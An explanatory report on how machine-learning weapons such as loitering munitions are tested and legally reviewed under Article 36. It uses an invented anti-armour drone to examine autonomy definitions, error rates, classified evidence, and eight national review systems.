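# Testing and reviewing machine-learning weapons when the evidence is classified

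## Learned weapons, weapons reviews and classified evidence

Armed forces test new weapons before issuing them to troops, and in many countries government lawyers also check whether troops could use them lawfully. Both tasks are harder for a learned weapon, in which a machine-learning model recognizes, selects or engages targets, or influences how this is done. A government that owns such a weapon can announce that it tested the weapon, that its lawyers approved it and that people stay in control. Most of the evidence for these claims is secret, some of it for good reason.

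The United States has published its rules most fully. The main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

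### Programmed rules and learned recognisers

Software can recognise targets without machine learning. For example, the programmers of a weapon that homes in on enemy radars can describe a radar's signal by its frequency band, pulse length and interval between pulses. If an incoming signal fits that description, the software reports a match. The rule may be a poor one (a civilian radar might share the band), but an engineer can read it and work out what the software will do with any signal. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found that existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple rules of this kind.

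Nobody has written a comparable rule for what a tank looks like, because the same vehicle can appear as a crisp side view in sunlight, a warm smudge in an infrared image or a gun barrel sticking out of a hedge. Developers therefore collect many images, have people label the ones that contain tanks, and run a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. The finished recogniser gives each image a score, and the software reports a tank if the score passes a threshold the developers chose.

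The developers can inspect all of those numbers and still be unable to predict how the recogniser will score a tank under a snow-covered tarpaulin. No single number stands for "turret" or "tracks". The score may even depend on something that happened to appear with tanks in the training images, such as churned mud. The ICRC warned that image recognition works without understanding meaning or context, and so produces mistakes that a human would never make.

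Mathematicians can prove narrow properties of some models, for example that no alteration below a certain size will change the model's answer for one image. But a proof that the recogniser finds tanks would need a formal definition of what a tank looks like, and engineers trained a model because they had no such definition. The main evidence therefore comes from testing, in which engineers show the recogniser objects they have already identified and count its errors. The count holds for conditions like those of the test. Engineers call a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use "distribution shift". Such shifts are common in war, and some are deliberate.

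### Who selects the target

Learning and autonomy are separate properties. A weapon that runs on fixed rules may pick its own targets, while a learned recogniser may only draw boxes on an operator's screen. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), stresses that the US categories depend on the operator's role, not the type of software.

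The US defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), as it has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. Some autonomous weapons are also operator-supervised, meaning operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. For example, the Patriot air-defence system in its automatic mode fires at incoming missiles unless the crew stops it.

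The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon system has to select the individual target or "specific target group" before the weapon engages it. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then strikes. Early versions could keep chasing a target after the radio link failed, but a person had already chosen that target.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how it is operated as well as on its hardware. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Used that way, the drone is semi-autonomous. Outside analysts have trouble categorizing even weapons in current use. CSIS describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous but says in the same passage that nobody has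 yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone.

The definition of a target group matters a good deal. The Department's examples are narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security finds it unclear how tightly bound a group must be, and suggests that "any armored vehicle" may be too broad. The directive's glossary rules out a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank. Suppose, though, that a brigade sends drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definitions do not settle Just Security's other question, which is whether drones that now hunt the tanks one by one are still engaging the group that a person selected.

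### An example weapon

One invented example is a loitering munition for use against armoured vehicles. A soldier draws a search area on a map, sets a time limit and launches the drone from a tube. It carries a daylight camera, an infrared camera and a learned recogniser, which its maker trained to pick out tanks and other armoured vehicles.

The munition has two modes. In confirmation mode, it transmits an image of each candidate and attacks only after the operator approves that candidate. The maker added search mode for places where jamming cuts the radio. In this mode, the munition attacks the first object whose score passes the threshold, provided the object is inside the area and time remains. If it finds nothing, it disarms its warhead and crashes.

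The weapon would be semi-autonomous if it had only confirmation mode. Search mode makes it autonomous, because "armoured vehicles" is a general class and the soldier who drew the box on the map did not select a particular vehicle. In search mode the weapon is also operator-supervised while the radio works, because an operator can call off an attack, but it is not when the radio is jammed. Automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS.

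Finally, suppose that trials found two weaknesses. In snow, the recogniser sometimes mistakes tracked farm machinery for armoured vehicles. It also often misses tanks under one common type of camouflage net.

### Predictability, reliability and human control

Reliability is how often a weapon performs as required, without failure, under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do in the conditions where they will use it. Human control is the ability of commanders and operators to decide, limit and stop its use of force. Official statements tend to conflate the three, but a weapon can do well on one and badly on the others.

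The ICRC uses the anti-radar loitering weapon to distinguish reliability from predictability. Such a weapon might detect the right signal and dive on it every time, which makes it very reliable. Its engineers know exactly what will trigger it, but the commander who launches it does not know which radar it will hit, when, or whether civilians will be nearby. If it has no radio link, nobody can call it back. The ICRC calls knowledge of the process predictability in a narrow sense, and knowledge of the outcome predictability in a broad sense. The anti-radar weapon lacks only the broad kind, but in a weapon with a learned recogniser the narrow kind is also in doubt.

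Predictability also depends on how people use the weapon. A smaller search area or a shorter time limit makes the example munition's behaviour easier to predict, even with the same software. Anyone judging its safety therefore needs to see the rules of use as well as the test scores.

Supervision is a limited safeguard because it depends on the operator having an accurate picture of the situation, enough time to act and a working means of intervening. The ICRC points to air-defence systems that shot down friendly aircraft before anyone could stop them.

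Governments also differ in what they promise. The US policy directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, not manual control of it. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official gave a stronger assurance, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive contains no such rule, and it sets out a process for approving weapons that select targets without an operator. Britain's phrase is "appropriate human oversight", and 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. An assurance of human control is therefore vague unless the government specifies which of these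 it means.

### Testing, legal review and policy approval

The example munition would face technical testing, a legal review and, in the United States, a further approval by senior officials.

Testers start from the weapon, its specification, its intended use and a list of ways the enemy might try to defeat it. Developmental testing takes place during design and measures the weapon against the specification. In operational testing, typical users try the weapon in realistic conditions before it is fielded. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the system matches its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification fits the real task. Verification of the munition might confirm that its recogniser reaches the required accuracy on a stored set of images. Validation would check whether those images resemble the fields and villages where soldiers will launch it.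 The Department of Defense requires such work for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The work produces performance figures, a record of failures and some proposed limits, such as a ban on search mode in snow.

The legal review draws on those results. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. The lawyers work from a description of the weapon, its intended use and any test evidence, and write an opinion, which may set conditions. If the testers never tried the munition near farms, the lawyers have no farm data to consider. Unal and Richard (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, suggest that states could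 require defence companies by contract to review their own products, in addition to the state's review.

In policy approval, the government decides whether it wants the weapon at all, even if it works and is lawful. In the US senior review, three top defence officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Officials see the design, test plans and a preliminary legal review before development, then test results and the completed legal review before fielding. Their approval covers a particular scope, and a substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets can take the weapon outside it. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, but the example munition would need it because of its search mode.

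These officials all accept some risk. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing such engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The directive gives no number for "acceptable", so an official who reports that a weapon passed is reporting that its errors, in the conditions tested, stayed below a limit the public has not seen. The lawyers and senior officials both rely on the test record, so cuts to testing would weaken their decisions too. In a letter of June 12, 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary what would offset the risks if a revised directive compressed testing (Gallego, 2026).

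### What stays secret, and why

Even the fact that a review took place can be secret. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's review or would do so, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Programmes typically withhold a few kinds of material about a learned weapon, most of which is useful to both inspectors and enemies.

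| Evidence | What an inspector learns | What an enemy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which vehicles, seasons and landscapes the data cover | Which ones they leave out, and perhaps how the state obtained the images |
| Performance figures | How often the weapon misses, and how often it picks the wrong object | How many decoys might be enough |
| Known weaknesses | Whether the limits on use deal with them | What to exploit |
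| Countermeasures tested | Whether the tests were realistic | Which tricks worked, and which the testers never thought of |
| Rules of use | When a person must approve an attack, and where the weapon may search | When to jam, and where to hide |

US officials protect such material under two regimes. They may classify information if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and Executive Order 13526 (2009) lists weapon systems and their vulnerabilities among the eligible subjects. The levels, in order of increasing expected damage, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. To see classified information, a reader needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Controlled unclassified information does not meet the standard for classification, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy still restricts who may handle it. Export-controlled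 technical drawings are a common example. Access requires a lawful government purpose but not a clearance, so a university laboratory under contract might see the munition's interface drawings while its miss rate under camouflage nets stayed Secret. Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that they do not reveal individually, as when a hundred trial reports may together show where the recogniser fails.

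The details that would prove a safety claim can also help an enemy defeat the weapon. The most convincing evidence that the munition is safe to use near farms would be a list of the conditions in which the recogniser confuses farm machinery with armour, together with the rule that forbids search mode in those conditions. An enemy commander who obtained both would know to park tanks among tractors in those conditions, such as when it snows. A full account of the trials would also reveal which camouflage net works best against the weapon. Better drafting cannot remove this conflict, because the Department of Defense counts the effects of jamming, spoofing and decoys as failures of the weapon. Demonstrating a low failure rate therefore requires a record of which decoys the testers tried and how well each one worked.

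The conflict is much milder for some evidence. An enemy gains little from the date of a legal review, the name of the office that signed it or the fact that independent testers took part. Secrecy can also lose its value once a weapon is used, because an enemy who recovers an unexploded munition may be able to extract the recogniser and try it against nets at leisure, while citizens of the country that fired it still cannot see the test results. Officials also have motives besides security for withholding a bad result. The executive order forbids them to classify information to conceal error or prevent embarrassment, but a person without access has no direct way to tell whether they obeyed.

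## What the Article 36 legal review has to decide

A state may keep its legal review of a weapon secret, but Article 36 is public, and it requires the state's lawyers to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". For a machine-learning weapon, "some" usually matters more, because a system that recognises targets well in one landscape and badly in another may be lawful to use in the first and unlawful in the second. The lawyers have to identify where its use would be lawful and where it would not.

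### When the duty applies

The duty covers the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, treats any weapons research a state conducts or funds, including work at a university, as "study". A review at the study stage can be light. It becomes more demanding in development, when engineers have prototypes and test results, and can be short again at adoption if the earlier reviews were thorough. For the example munition, lawyers might first ask whether a weapon that picks its own vehicles could be lawful at all, and later whether this recogniser is good enough, given the errors it makes.

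A state that buys the munition abroad has to do its own review. It cannot rely on the maker's assurances or the exporting state's approval, partly because it may use the weapon differently. An army that fights in snow would learn little from a review based on desert trials. In Article 36, "new" means new to the state. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), written for the ICRC, covers weapons that other armies have used for years and modified versions of existing weapons.

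Article 36 covers private development less clearly. If a company builds a weapon with its own money for sale on the open market, Buchan thinks the duty to review it begins when a government examines the product, for example to decide on an export licence. By then the company may have finished training the recogniser.

### Weapons, means and methods

The Protocol does not define these terms. Lawyers generally treat a weapon as an instrument for attacks, meaning acts of violence against an adversary. Some states, such as Denmark and the United States, also include whole weapon systems in the term. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a review of a missile must consider a targeting sensor installed in it. By the same reasoning, the munition's cameras and recogniser are part of the weapon. A method of warfare is a general way of using a weapon, and Buchan gives swarms of drones as an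 example. An army that planned to launch forty of the munitions over one area in search mode would therefore need to review that practice, even if its lawyers had already approved single launches.

A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Whether this covers decision-support software is less settled. Israel used several such programs in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Lavender marked people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel marked buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracked people to their homes. Officers made the final targeting decisions, but Buchan classes all three programs as means of warfare because they help people choose targets. Buchan would exempt software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. The case for review is stronger if officers tend to defer to the software. Human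 Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that automation bias and opaque models can weaken the human judgement that legal compliance depends on.

How the software is classified matters in practice in the United States, which reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare more generally. Suppose the army instead ran the munition's recogniser on a laptop to mark vehicles in drone video for artillery crews. It would still confuse farm machinery with armoured vehicles in snow. On Buchan's reading, lawyers would have to review it, but US officials could argue that it was neither a weapon nor an integral part of one. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja write that such narrow arguments make reviews less useful. They favour a functional approach,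 in which lawyers look at what a tool does and whether international law regulates it.

### Whether the duty binds states outside the Protocol

More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel are not, so Article 36 could bind them only as customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as legally binding. Those who argue that Article 36 is customary law cite the large number of parties and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which already provided for states to consider future weapons.

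Buchan sees two problems with the argument. Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, so most parties probably do not follow the supposed custom. The practice of states outside the treaty also counts heavily, and it weighs against a customary rule. The United States has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law" and describes its own reviews as policy. Israel said in 2016 that reviews were the best way for a state to ensure that it used only lawful means of warfare, but that Article 36 did not bind it. Sources disagree about whether Israel conducts reviews. Buchan lists it among the states that do, while the legal journal JUSTICE says that the United States, unlike Israel, has adopted review procedures without joining the Protocol.

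Lawand and colleagues argue for a similar duty on another basis. A state that must not use illegal weapons presumably has to find out which of its weapons are illegal, so they say all states should conduct reviews. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons*, an article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2017, likewise treats Article 36 as a statement of the older duty to carry out legal obligations in good faith. Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, come close to this position in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. They deny that Article 36 is generally regarded as custom, but infer a responsibility to assess new weapons from other commitments, such as the promise to respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it.

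Buchan accepts this route too, but notes that it leads to a narrower duty. The state must review a weapon only before fielding it, not during study and development, and only against international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), not all the international law that applies to the state. The later timing matters for a learned weapon because the maker has by then chosen the training data and the threshold, and a lawyer who objects can do little except restrict or reject the weapon. US policy covers much of this gap with its earlier reviews, but a government can change its own policy without breaking a treaty.

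### The legal tests

Reviewers first check whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon. Such rules cover weapons such as poison, chemical and biological weapons, and lasers designed to blind. Some treaties, such as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, bind only their members. No rule specifically bans autonomous weapons yet, so an autonomous explosive munition for use against vehicles would probably pass this step.

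If no specific rule settles the matter, the reviewers turn to general rules. One prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injury to combatants out of proportion to the military purpose. Lawand and colleagues list the evidence reviewers need to apply this rule, including the expected size of wounds, the likely death rate and whether a field hospital could treat the injuries. Whether the example munition breaks the rule depends almost entirely on its warhead and very little on its recogniser.

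The recogniser matters much more to the rule against inherently indiscriminate weapons. A weapon breaks this rule if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Reviewers therefore need to know how accurate and reliable the targeting mechanism is. They judge the weapon's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse. Enemy deception is not misuse by the operator, so if the army expects its opponents to use decoys, trials without them do not represent expected use.

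The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) applies this rule strictly. In its view, using a weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing", and the concern is greatest if the weapon keeps learning after an attack begins. How much this rules out depends on what counts as an explanation. Hardly any modern image recogniser would pass if engineers had to account for each score. A well-tested recogniser with a fixed model might pass if it were enough to know which objects trigger an attack, how often and in what conditions. By that standard, the munition's trouble with snow would not make it inherently indiscriminate, because soldiers could still direct it at tanks in other conditions.

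Lawyers also disagree about the Martens clause, which says that people in cases no treaty covers are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience". Lawand and colleagues want reviewers to consider it as a possible ground for rejecting a weapon, while Buchan regards it only as an aid to interpreting other rules. If the clause were a separate test, weapons that select human targets by themselves would be much harder to approve.

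### When targeting rules enter the review

Three further rules govern individual attacks. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm.

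On the narrow view, these rules are mostly a matter for commanders, because a lawyer reviewing a weapon cannot know how much military value a hill will have three years later or who will be living beside it. McKee and Colclough describe US reviews as asking whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it falls into a prohibited category. US practice is broader than these three questions suggest, because if a weapon passes, the lawyers also consider restrictions on its use and may recommend training or rules of engagement.

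Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano take the broad view in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), arguing that the review should include targeting rules when a system itself performs assessments under them. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes target selection as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in several stages. A weapon can therefore carry out part of that process while people do the rest.

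In the munition's confirmation mode, an operator still judges each candidate target. In search mode, the threshold the developers chose determines how much doubt about a vehicle is acceptable, and the review may be the last time a lawyer examines that choice. The category "armoured vehicles" also poses a legal problem, because it includes the armoured ambulances that some armies use, which the law protects.

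Legal responsibility stays with people. The ICRC argues that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, throughout the search area and for as long as the weapon is active. A commander cannot be satisfied of this in search mode without knowing how the recogniser performs around farms, ambulances and wrecks. Proportionality is harder still to ensure, because if the munition does not check for civilians near a tank, the commander can protect them only by choosing the area and time carefully. The ICRC adds that the rule on precautions may require the commander to use another weapon if one is feasible and would let a person intervene before the strike. This could mean using confirmation mode while the radio works.

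The broad view is more convincing for search mode, because the commander who is supposed to apply the rules is relying on decisions already built into the weapon. It also requires more evidence. To show that a weapon is not inherently indiscriminate, a government needs evidence that soldiers can direct it properly in its expected use, but to show that a commander can obey the targeting rules with it, the government needs error rates for each kind of terrain, season and civilian object. An announcement that a weapon "passed legal review" does not show which kind of evidence the lawyers asked for.

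### From test results to a legal finding

The law sets no maximum error rate, so reviewers have to work out what the errors would mean in use. Suppose that in snow trials the recogniser accepted 90% of tanks and 15% of tractors as targets. If the search area holds two tanks and twenty tractors, and the munition meets them in random order and judges each once, the chance that its first attack hits a tractor is about 58%. If the recogniser accepts only 0.5% of tractors in dry summer weather, that chance falls to about 4%. In snow with two tractors instead of twenty, it is about 11%. The number of civilian vehicles in the area can matter as much as the recogniser's accuracy, so reviewers often attach conditions instead of giving a plain yes or no.

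The weakness against camouflage nets affects the legal answer as well as military performance. A munition that fails to recognize a tank under a net keeps flying, and it may then select a civilian vehicle, such as a tractor, as its target.

A reviewer might turn a set of invented trial results into findings like these:

| Trial result | Possible finding |
|---|---|
| Operators in confirmation mode reject nearly every tractor, in all seasons | Approve this mode |
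| Search mode rarely accepts tractors in dry summer weather | Approve it for open country where scouts have found few or no civilian vehicles, with a short time limit |
| Search mode often accepts tractors in snow | Forbid search mode in snow and require an operator's confirmation |
| Nobody tested search mode near armoured ambulances | Withhold approval for areas where they operate until tests are complete |

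Buchan gives a similar example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Buchan proposes that the reviewer give commanders a checklist to ensure they use the vehicle only in conditions where it tested well. Other possible limits include restricting it to defensive use and requiring direct human control at all times.

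Commanders can make limits like these binding by writing them into rules of engagement or operating procedures. A checklist is weaker, because a soldier under fire can ignore it. Engineers can also change the weapon, for example by disabling search mode in snow, if the weapon can detect snow reliably. If no limit would be adequate, the reviewer has to refuse approval. The reviewer might have to refuse the example munition if the army expected to fight mainly in snowy farmland under constant jamming, where confirmation mode would seldom work.

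### A good record without an explanation

Buchan warns that a weapon may distinguish combatants from civilians very well in tests without there being a sound technical explanation for its success, in which case its compliance might be "more luck than judgement".

A recogniser could pass its trials by luck in two ways. A short run of successes may be a fluke, which more trials of the same kind would expose. The recogniser may also succeed consistently for the wrong reason. One that relies on churned mud to identify tanks may score well in a thousand trials on a muddy range and then attack a tractor in a ploughed field. Repeating the trials on that range would not reveal the fault. Testers would have to show it tanks on clean roads and tractors in mud, which they might not think to do unless they already suspected the problem.

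Buchan is therefore right that a test score alone is not enough, but there are remedies other than a full explanation. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what they do in particular groups of patients. Varied trials can likewise support approval of a weapon in the conditions they covered. The comparison is weaker in war, where an enemy looks for conditions that the testers missed. Without an explanation, lawyers have little basis for approving the weapon beyond the tested conditions. Buchan proposes a similar remedy, in which technical experts must satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to impose strict limits or refuse approval.

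### Whether national reviews are enough

The British campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the provision, argued in a 2016 briefing paper that national reviews cannot replace new international rules on autonomous weapons. Only states considering such a weapon would review it, and they would not have to share the result. Countries apply different laws and interpret them differently, so two could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. There is no agreed standard for how much human control is necessary. The group also found a lack of evidence that reviews had stopped problematic weapons, and objected to leaving a decision about the future of warfare to small teams of mostly legal experts.

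According to Goussac and Liivoja, some states proposed during the Protocol's negotiation that a special international mechanism assess new weapons, but the idea did not gain broad support, and the Protocol left reviews to each state.

Defenders of national reviews reply that these reviews can be more specific than general rules. Sanders and Copeland argue in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that a proper review can prevent the use of inherently unlawful weapons and restrict others where they cannot comply with the law predictably and reliably. Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders developed the case in *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023). In a passage that Buchan quotes, they say that because artillery and mortars affect a wide area, a reviewer may recommend that troops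 not use them against targets among civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk of collateral damage. The test findings on snow and farmland would likewise support limits that commanders could make binding on their troops.

This is a good argument for reviews, but a poor one against new rules. A treaty could require human approval for every attack in a populated area, but it could not specify how one army's recogniser behaves in snow, so states would still need tests and reviews to apply it. A review can establish how often the munition hits tractors, but not what risk other countries should have to accept. The ICRC similarly expects a rigorous review under existing law to produce many of the limits it recommends, but it still wants a treaty, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires. Without a treaty, the state that imposed the limits can relax them,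 and Article 36 does not require it to tell anyone.

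## How national legal reviews are run and what they disclose

The claim that fewer than 20 countries conduct legal reviews, compared with more than 170 parties to Additional Protocol I, is poorly sourced. Buchan (2026) took the figure from *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), a short article by Patrick Griffiths in The Strategist that gives no source for it. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives an older estimate of 12 to 15 parties known to have a review mechanism out of 174, or about 7% to 9%. Buchan's use of the 2019 figure seven years later suggests that nobody has published a better one.

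The two estimates also count different things. Griffiths wrote of countries worldwide, which could include the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol. If he counted both, at most 17 parties were known to conduct reviews. Attendance at meetings is a poor substitute for a count. The ICRC invited representatives of 13 countries to a seminar on Article 36 in late 2018, partly to help them learn how to meet the obligation.

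The true number could be higher, because a state can review weapons without a standing body. Buchan notes that Article 36 allows an ad hoc committee, a single defence official or even a battlefield commander to do it, provided the reviewer has the necessary legal expertise. Some states that say nothing may be complying. Boulanin suggests that many of the others may not know about the duty, may lack money and lawyers, or may have no arms industry and trust the exporting country to have checked, although an importer has to do its own review.

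### Eight national systems compared

The fullest public comparison of national reviews, *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), is now nine years old. It summarises nine governments' answers to a questionnaire, so it records what they said they did, and some arrangements may have changed since. Australia was not among the nine, so its row below draws on a rule that the Australian Department of Defence released under freedom-of-information law, and on an article by Colonel Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024).

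| Country | Who reviews, and with which technical experts | When | Force of the finding | Access to records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Defence legal officers, with technical and other specialists for autonomous weapons | At every formal decision point, and before the weapon enters service | Review is compulsory; force of the finding not stated | The review guide is internal, but Copeland has described its structure |
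| Germany | Steering group led by ministry lawyers, with members from equipment, planning and operations | As early as possible, in phases if the weapon is complex | Binding unless overruled | Decided case by case |
| Netherlands | Commission chaired by the Chief of Defence; its working group includes lawyers, equipment officials and medical staff | When a service asks to buy or introduce a weapon | The minister's decision binds the armed forces | Government employees who need to know |
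| Norway | Committee led by ministry lawyers, with members from the defence logistics and research bodies | Usually at the concept or study phase | Advisory, but carries significant weight | Not stated |
| Sweden | Independent delegation of lawyers and arms technology, medical and military experts | On request, preferably early | Advisory; the requesting agency can appeal to the government | Anyone can request unclassified decisions |
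| Switzerland | Law of Armed Conflict Section of the defence ministry, which can consult specialists | From the drafting of specifications onwards | A purchase needs confirmation that the weapon is lawful | Not stated |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers, who consult scientists, engineers and other experts | Varies; can last as long as development | Formal written advice; binding force not stated | Not stated |
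| United States | Lawyers authorised by the Department of Defense, mostly in the armed services | No single stage set by general policy | A legal opinion, which may advise on limits | Classified |

France and Israel are missing because the compendium does not cover them. France took part in a 2015 SIPRI seminar where states shared their experience of reviews. The public evidence on Israel is mainly its 2016 statement in favour of reviews, which contains little detail about who carries them out.

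Reviewing bodies in these systems seldom have both independence and binding authority. Sweden's delegation, set up in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, is not part of the government. It can refuse approval and urge an agency to change a design, but it cannot stop the purchase. In the Netherlands, the final decision binds the armed forces, but the head of those forces chairs the commission, and the minister who signs the decision also runs the department buying the weapon. In Switzerland, the lawyers' role is called advice, but a purchase cannot go ahead without a positive legal finding.

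Whether a review's finding is binding can be hard to establish, even for a country that answers questions. In 2015 Boulanin described the German group's assessment as a non-binding recommendation. Two years later the compendium described it as binding unless overruled. A regulation that Germany adopted in June 2016 may explain the change, but the two publications also give different dates for the group's creation, March 2005 and March 2015.

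### Engineers on the panel

Sweden, Norway, Germany and the Netherlands include technical bodies as members of the review. In Britain and Switzerland, lawyers run the review and call in experts. Membership is useful because an engineer can raise a problem that the lawyers would not have known to ask about. If the makers of the example munition state in its file that they tested the recogniser "in all seasons", an engineer may ask how many trials took place in snow.

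Britain has another way to catch such errors. Before the lawyers sign their advice, the experts they consulted must confirm that the information in it is correct. A second lawyer then reviews it. This should prevent a lawyer from misreporting a test result, but it is less likely to reveal that nobody ran a test, since the experts are confirming what the document contains.

A seat for "arms technology" does not guarantee that a review body includes someone who understands machine learning. An expert on warheads may be unable to judge whether a set of training images is adequate. Buchan says reviewers need not be technologists but must understand the weapon well enough to follow its training process and test results. He therefore doubts that commanders and their legal advisers could properly review complex AI on the battlefield, where they may be unable to reach the right specialists. Some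 urgent reviews carry a similar risk. Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand allow a faster procedure for operational needs, and in Belgium legal advisers can give an answer on their own when the full commission cannot meet in time.

### What the reviewers get to see

All these reviews start from information supplied by the manufacturer or by the officials who want the weapon. Independent testing is usually optional. Switzerland runs its own tests "if necessary", the British ministry "may" do so, and the Dutch seek extra tests where time and resources allow. Sweden's delegation relies on the requesting agency to ensure that the weapon has had the right tests, though the delegation can ask for more information if the results are hard to interpret or fall short of scientific criteria.

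The Dutch commission never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful. If it cannot run specialist tests itself, it can ask the armed forces or a research institute to run them, or have the manufacturer run them to the commission's requirements. It sometimes relies on another government's legal assessment if that government explains its reasoning or has earned trust in earlier dealings.

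A more serious difficulty is that Dutch reviewers do not usually treat reliability as part of the legal review. They leave it to procurement officials, who care about it because unreliable weapons endanger troops and waste money. That division works well enough when the fault is a jammed rifle, but an error by the example munition can mean an attack on a tractor, and a procurement team interested mainly in destroying tanks might never ask for the figures on tractors. Legal reviewers do consider concerns about a weapon's targeting, and they can consider reliability data if they receive them. This is only a partial remedy, because whether they would discover the snow problem depends on what is in the file.

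German reviewers ask for more at the outset. The file must normally state how reliable the weapon is and describe the risks that remain when troops use it as intended. Germany also asks whether there is "a sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" for lawful use. Suppose the tests supported using search mode only in dry weather and open country with few civilian vehicles. A German group would have to decide whether using the weapon in those conditions would be lawful, and also whether the conditions occur often enough to justify buying it.

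Countries also differ on whether they review software that informs an attack but is not part of a weapon. Norway requires a legal assessment of systems that support operational planning. If its army ran the munition's recogniser on a laptop to find targets for artillery, Norway would therefore have a clearer basis than most countries for reviewing it.

### Australia's functional review

Australia has been unusually open about how it intends to review autonomous weapons. Copeland wrote in March 2024 that until recently no state had publicly disclosed its approach to reviewing them. The Australian Defence Force had just revised its internal guide into three parts. One sets out definitions and responsibilities, another takes legal officers through a conventional review, and a new third adds the analysis needed for autonomous weapons and other emerging technology.

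Copeland takes the broad view that targeting rules belong in the review of a weapon that performs targeting tasks. Copeland therefore adds a "functional review" of whether the software can carry out those tasks lawfully. This review covers only the functions that the targeting rules regulate. For the example munition, those would include recognising and selecting vehicles, but probably not holding a steady altitude.

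A review of search mode based on the questions Copeland lists would go roughly as follows. The lawyers identify the rules, such as distinction, that govern the choice of a vehicle, and decide what standard of performance would satisfy them. They establish where soldiers would use the mode and obtain its technical and performance data. They then analyse the legal risk in each setting, decide how much human control is needed to keep the mode lawful, and confirm who is responsible for its use. They also look for problems of reliability, predictability or explainability that create legal risk.

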